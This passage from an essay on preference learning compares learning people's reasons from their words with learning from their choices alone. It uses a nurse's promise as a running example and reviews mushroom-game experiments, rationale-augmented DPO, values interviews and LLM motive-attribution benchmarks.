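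Exclusion is harder to handle. If Petra's promise rules out leaving for money but not for her family, a single penalty for breaking it may not fit her choices, as with Hana, and the network would need a separate value for each reason for leaving. A Humean can accept this, since Petra may well have a special aversion to breaking her word for money. The network would then contain much of what the record of reasons does, but labelled as desires.

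Neither Petra's values nor her beliefs determine which consideration moved her on the day, so the network would need a separate entry for that, and another for whether she endorses what moved her. De Font-Reaulx leaves a related question open. If someone values smoking only because he falsely believes it is harmless, should a machine help him get what he wants, or what he would want if he knew the truth?

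Correcting the smoker's belief in the network removes the value of smoking, but correcting Petra's belief might not be enough to predict what she would do. Suppose her manager got her to make her promise by lying that the ward would otherwise close. Learning the truth doesn't change the fact that she promised, so the network still gives leaving a penalty of 5. Many people would say the lie released her from the promise. To predict whether Petra would agree, a learner has to know what she thinks cancels a promise, and she may never have faced a choice that showed it.

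## Learning reasons from what people say

Petra could say, "I promised to stay until spring, so I can't leave unless my manager releases me, however much they pay." From this, a program can learn her reason for staying, what would free her to leave, and that more money wouldn't make a difference. It couldn't learn any of this from watching her refuse the same offer twenty times. She can also say whether the promise would still bind her if her manager had got it by lying, though she may never face a choice that shows this. She could be mistaken, but a program can check what she says against what she does later.

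### Instructions and descriptions

A person can tell a machine what to do or tell it what matters. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in a game about picking mushrooms. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours with three textures, and a mushroom's value is the sum of its colour's value and its texture's value. A guide who knows these values can give a tourist an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spotted is worth +1". The tourist then picks one mushroom from a patch of three, and may go on to patches the guide hasn't seen.

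If the tourist will visit H patches, the usefulness of a message is

(1/H) × present value + (1 − 1/H) × future value

The present value is his expected reward in the first patch, and the future value is his average expected reward over all the patches he might meet. When H is 1, only the present value counts, and an instruction works best. But any one kind of mushroom grows in only a third of the 84 possible patches, so the instruction is often useless in later patches. Knowing what green is worth helps him in three quarters of the patches, the ones with both green and non-green mushrooms.

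In an experiment, 99 people played the guide and sent 2,772 messages. They preferred instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when he had more. A program that interpreted each message literally then earned an average of 0.79 per future patch, where random choices would earn 0 and perfect choices 1.75. A second program, built on the assumption that guides choose helpful messages, inferred which values and how many patches the guide probably had in mind. It earned 0.94. The programs then made 25 choices of their own and learned from the results. The literal program fell 10.23 points short of perfect choices, the second program 9.55, and a program that had received no message 12.14.

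Sumers and colleagues did not include a program that learned only from the guide's choices, so their experiment doesn't directly measure what words add to the information in choices. But an instruction is similar to a choice. From "take the spotted red one", the better program infers which values would make that mushroom the best pick, much as inverse reinforcement learning would if the guide had taken it.

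### Asking which features mattered

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared learning from people's words with learning from their choices alone. Its learner asks people which of two options they prefer and which features were important to the decision. It assumes that any feature they don't mention made no difference. If someone picks a mushroom for its colour, the learner adds a comparison in which the mushrooms' weights are swapped and the one with the better colour still wins. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can become 2⁵ = 32 comparisons.

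Peng and colleagues tested this with simulated users, then with real people's written descriptions for a flight-booking task, from which GPT-4 extracted the relevant features. They then recruited 36 people, in three groups of 12, to answer 30 questions each about mushrooms. In all three tests, a learner that received comparisons of whole options needed fewer examples if it also received comparisons of single features and a statement of what mattered. With mushrooms, the advantage was greatest when only one feature in six affected the value. The people who gave the extra information did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

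The assumption about unmentioned features can mislead the learner. If asked why she refused the new post, Petra would probably mention only her promise. The learner would infer that pay doesn't matter to her, and would have no grounds for predicting that she would leave for a higher salary once her manager released her from the promise. It could avoid this mistake by also asking what counted in favour of the option she rejected. Peng and colleagues point out that some preferences don't break down into features, as when someone prefers footballs to basketballs without caring about size or bounce.

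In both mushroom experiments, the researchers told the participants exactly what made a mushroom valuable. People choosing a job or school have no such list. The messages also covered only which features were good, bad or important, so neither experiment tested whether words can teach a program what would cancel a reason, which is where Petra's sentence has the clearest advantage over her choices.

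### Adding rationales to comparisons

A rationale, which is a stated reason recorded as data, can include such exceptions because it is ordinary text. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add one to each comparison used to train a language model. They start from direct preference optimisation and add a second term:

loss = −log P(preferred answer wins) − γ log P(rationale | question, preference)

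Reducing the loss teaches the model both to favour the winning answer and to explain why it won. The number γ sets how much the explanation counts. Compared with the same method without rationales, training with them needed as little as a third of the data. With equal data, it raised the model's win rate against its version before preference training by 8 to 9 per cent. It also made the model less prone to long-winded and untruthful answers.

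But a language model wrote the rationales, not the annotators. Just and colleagues showed it the two answers, told it which one had been preferred, and asked it to explain why. This information doesn't show whether an annotator valued accuracy or politeness, so the improvement can't come from new information about why these people chose as they did. The rationales probably direct training towards differences that people usually care about and away from accidental ones, such as length. That is useful, but the result doesn't show what the annotators' own reasons would add.

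### Interviews about values

An interviewer can ask people for their own reasons and follow up on the answers. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed having a language model interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice. In 2025, Edelman and others considered what such a record should contain. As Li describes their view, a thin model of someone's values contains little about what she values or why it should guide anyone, whereas a thick model defines the value and includes a justification for it. They worry that machines aligned with thin values will entrench habits that come from manipulation, addiction or unequal power.

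A video app might record that a teenager watches for three hours every night. An interviewer could learn that he watches to have something to talk about with his friends, and that he thinks an hour would be plenty. The app's record is accurate, but the interview would be a better guide for a machine meant to help him.

Requiring a justification gives up some of decision theory's neutrality, because somebody must decide which justifications are good enough. An interview with a fluent chatbot might also create the reasons it records, as Strandberg's altered survey answers did. Asking people whether the interview captured their values would not detect this. A better test is to interview one group, have another spend the same time ranking options, and see which method better predicts what people choose a month later.

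### How well language models judge motives

A machine that learns from what people say also has to understand it. In 2024, Mehdi Khamassi and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could do this. According to Li's summary, the models could identify a value such as human dignity when familiar patterns of words were enough, but failed in ambiguous situations that required them to understand causes and intentions. Those models are now old, and the results of later studies are more mixed.

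*MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) has 600 multiple-choice questions, three for each of 200 detailed situations. One question asks for the motive behind an action, one asks what someone with a given motive would do, and one asks for both. In one situation, an astrophysicist sacrifices sleep to prepare a speech and seems unusually tense. The correct answer is that she fears falling short of her audience's standards, and the wrong ones include wanting research funding. Of the 29 models tested, GPT-4o did best. It chose the right motive 94 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the source of the situations, and answered all three questions correctly in 81 per cent of situations.

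Yong and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4o falls short of human reasoning, but their figures don't quite show this. They count an answer as correct if most annotators agreed on it, and they report no separate score for individual people. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 82.5 per cent of the questions, and at least three on 98.2 per cent, so the average annotator gave the most popular answer at most about 93 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's average on single questions was also about 93 per cent. The comparison is rough, since Yong and colleagues corrected some questions afterwards, but GPT-4o may have been about as good as an ordinary person at guessing what most people would say.

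*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by telling stories in pictures and text. In one story, Debbie, alone at a formal dinner, reaches for a phone. At first she seems curious or bored. Two pictures later, the phone shows a family photograph, and the best explanation is that she misses the people in it. Chung and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash, o4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,000 such stories. An answer counted as correct only if it picked exactly the right set of motives. When the options were drawn from 16 specific desires, such as status or independence, Gemini 3 Flash did best with 30.7 per cent correct, while people scored 63.9 per cent. When they were drawn from eight broader needs, the best model, Phi-4-multimodal, scored 52.9 per cent and people scored 78.6 per cent. Every model answered all the questions about a story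 correctly for fewer than 1 per cent of stories.

The exact-match rule partly explains the low scores, because most of the stronger models tended to add motives that the annotators had left out. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, the best model scored 46.0 for specific desires and people scored 72.9. The human scores may overstate how well most people would do, because they come from three computer science students, and three others with the same background had supplied the correct answers. The gap is still wide, but it doesn't show how the strongest current models would do, since Chung and colleagues mostly tested small or inexpensive ones.

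### The same verdict for different motives

A model can also judge an action as people do but attribute different motives to the person who did it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a case in which a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated her character and motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Dreher had five models do the same. The table shows how much the average rating changes when she reports the fraud instead of keeping quiet, for the models and, for comparison, the smaller group of people.

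| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility to a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated the doctor's character more highly when she reported the fraud. But people did not think she was any keener to help others, and suspected her of more hostility, whereas every model rated her as kinder. In four of the five models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b), suspected hostility was also less closely related to the rating of her character than it was for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, but its ratings were often at the top of the scale, which makes the comparison unreliable.

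A researcher who looked only at the verdicts would think that the models understood the doctor much as people do. The difference between the models' and people's explanations of her action would matter if she turned out to have a grudge against the colleague who did the billing. A model that had attributed her action to kindness should then revise its assessment of her much more than people who already suspected a grudge.

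### Three achievements that tests confuse

Someone who explains Petra's refusal might give a *plausible* reason, one that a nurse in her position could well have. He might identify the reason that *Petra* acted on, or predict what she would do without that reason. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee doing the others. "She didn't want the longer journey" is plausible but wrong. Someone might know about the promise without realising that a release would cancel it. And the nurse who had made the same promise but also hated travelling would refuse even after a release, so a correct prediction about her doesn't necessarily show which reason she acted on.

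The tests above differ in what they count as a correct answer:

| Test | What counts as correct | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | The answer most annotators chose | Plausible reasons |
| Chung and colleagues | The motives annotators found in the story so far | Plausible reasons, given the evidence |
| Wu and Dreher | People's average ratings | Whether models and people suspect the same motives |
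| Sumers and colleagues, Peng and colleagues | Good choices among new options | Prediction, when the researchers have assigned the values |

None of these tests compares an explanation with a real person's actual reason for acting. Debbie and the doctor are fictional, so there is nothing to find out about them beyond what a reader would reasonably conclude. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover how a character's motives would change if her circumstances did, and they warn against using it to infer real people's motives in hiring or policing.

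A better test would replace the outside observers in Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes with a language model, and compare its results with and without access to each person's own account of her reasons. This would still measure average weights and not the reason for a single choice. Researchers could also ask the model to predict what each person would choose if the options no longer differed on the feature she mentioned, and then offer her that choice to check the prediction.

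Such a test should also check that the model distinguishes between people. Wu and Dreher gave their models descriptions of the respondents to imitate, including their age, gender and whether they were students, but these details barely affected the ratings. A model that attributes much the same motives to everyone can score well for giving plausible reasons and still help little in understanding Petra.

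### Whether comparisons already teach reasons

The main objection to collecting reasons is that a large model trained only on comparisons may already represent people's reasons. To predict which of two letters a person will prefer, it helps to detect whether each letter is honest and whether it is kind. A model that predicts millions of such comparisons well might therefore have internal states that track honesty and kindness separately, although nobody labelled either. Language models are also trained on many explanations of why people do things before they are trained on comparisons. If they already represent these reasons, asking people for them would add no new information.

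This seems plausible for reasons in general, but less so for a particular person's reasons, since even a very large model can't tell apart two annotators whose recorded choices are identical. More comparisons would help only if the two disagreed on some of them and the records showed who made each choice. Asking each annotator for a sentence explaining their choices might be cheaper than collecting those extra comparisons.

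Some evidence suggests that reward models often get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' critiques of pairs of answers with critiques written by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the answer people preferred but gave a flawed critique 26 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a smaller model built to judge answers. In mathematics, a correct answer hardly ever came with faulty working. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training a reward model only to pick the right answer made its reasons less like people's. Rewarding it for matching human reasons as well raised a measure of agreement from 25 to 37 per cent.

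A defender of comparisons can reply that these results concern only models' explanations. A model's explanation, like a shopper's, need not reflect how it reached its verdict, so the model might weigh the right considerations and describe them badly. The rationales of Just and colleagues offer some support for both sides. They improved training even when the model that wrote them was no larger than the one that learned from them. This suggests that the model being trained already had much of the relevant knowledge, as the objection claims, but that training on comparisons alone had not led it to use that knowledge.

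Researchers could settle more of this by training three copies of one model on the same people's choices. One copy would get only the choices, another would also get the reasons those people gave, and the third would instead get plausible reasons written by a language model. All three would then predict what the same people do when the stated reason no longer applies. If the copy trained only on choices did as well as the others, the objection would be right. If both kinds of reason helped equally, then words improve learning, but not because they come from the person who made the choice. There would be a case for collecting people's own reasons only if they helped more than the generated ones. Repeating the experiment with more choices would show whether that advantage disappears.

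It would also help to look inside the model. The researchers would have to find an internal state that represents Petra's promise, alter it, and see whether the predicted choice changes as it would if her manager released her from the promise. Finding the state wouldn't be enough, because the model might represent the promise without using it to predict her choice.

### Learning to justify instead of explain

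The opposite worry is that a model trained on stated reasons will learn to produce good justifications, whether or not those reasons motivated anyone. People sometimes give respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds, and a model rewarded for matching what people write will learn to give those reasons too. A rise in agreement from 25 to 37 per cent could mean that the model now weighs the same considerations as people do, or that it has become better at imitating what they write.

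Existing models already seem to judge people too favorably. Wu and Dreher's models attributed more kindness and less hostility to the doctor than people did. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4o's mistakes often came from assuming that people follow moral and social norms. In one question about a country musician who had been touring barbecue restaurants, GPT-4o predicted that she would hold a charity concert, whereas most people thought she would write a song about the trip. A model with this tendency would readily mistake Victor for someone like Ellen, and Victor's own explanation might make that mistake more likely.

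However, people do not always give the most convenient account. Some guides in the mushroom game could have helped the tourist more by exaggerating, for instance by saying that spots were worth +2 when they were worth +1, but they regularly chose the true message. The truth about a mushroom's value doesn't reflect badly on the guide, though, so this doesn't show that people would be as candid about their reasons for rejecting a job applicant.

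One remedy is to score a stated reason by how well it predicts what the person does when circumstances change, rather than by how closely it resembles what people usually say. If Victor says he cares about honesty, a program should predict that he will give correct change to a customer who can't check it, and should give his explanation less weight if he doesn't. This requires waiting for a revealing case or creating one. A researcher can easily create one in a game about mushrooms, but can't expect Petra's manager to release her from a promise to test a program's theory about her.
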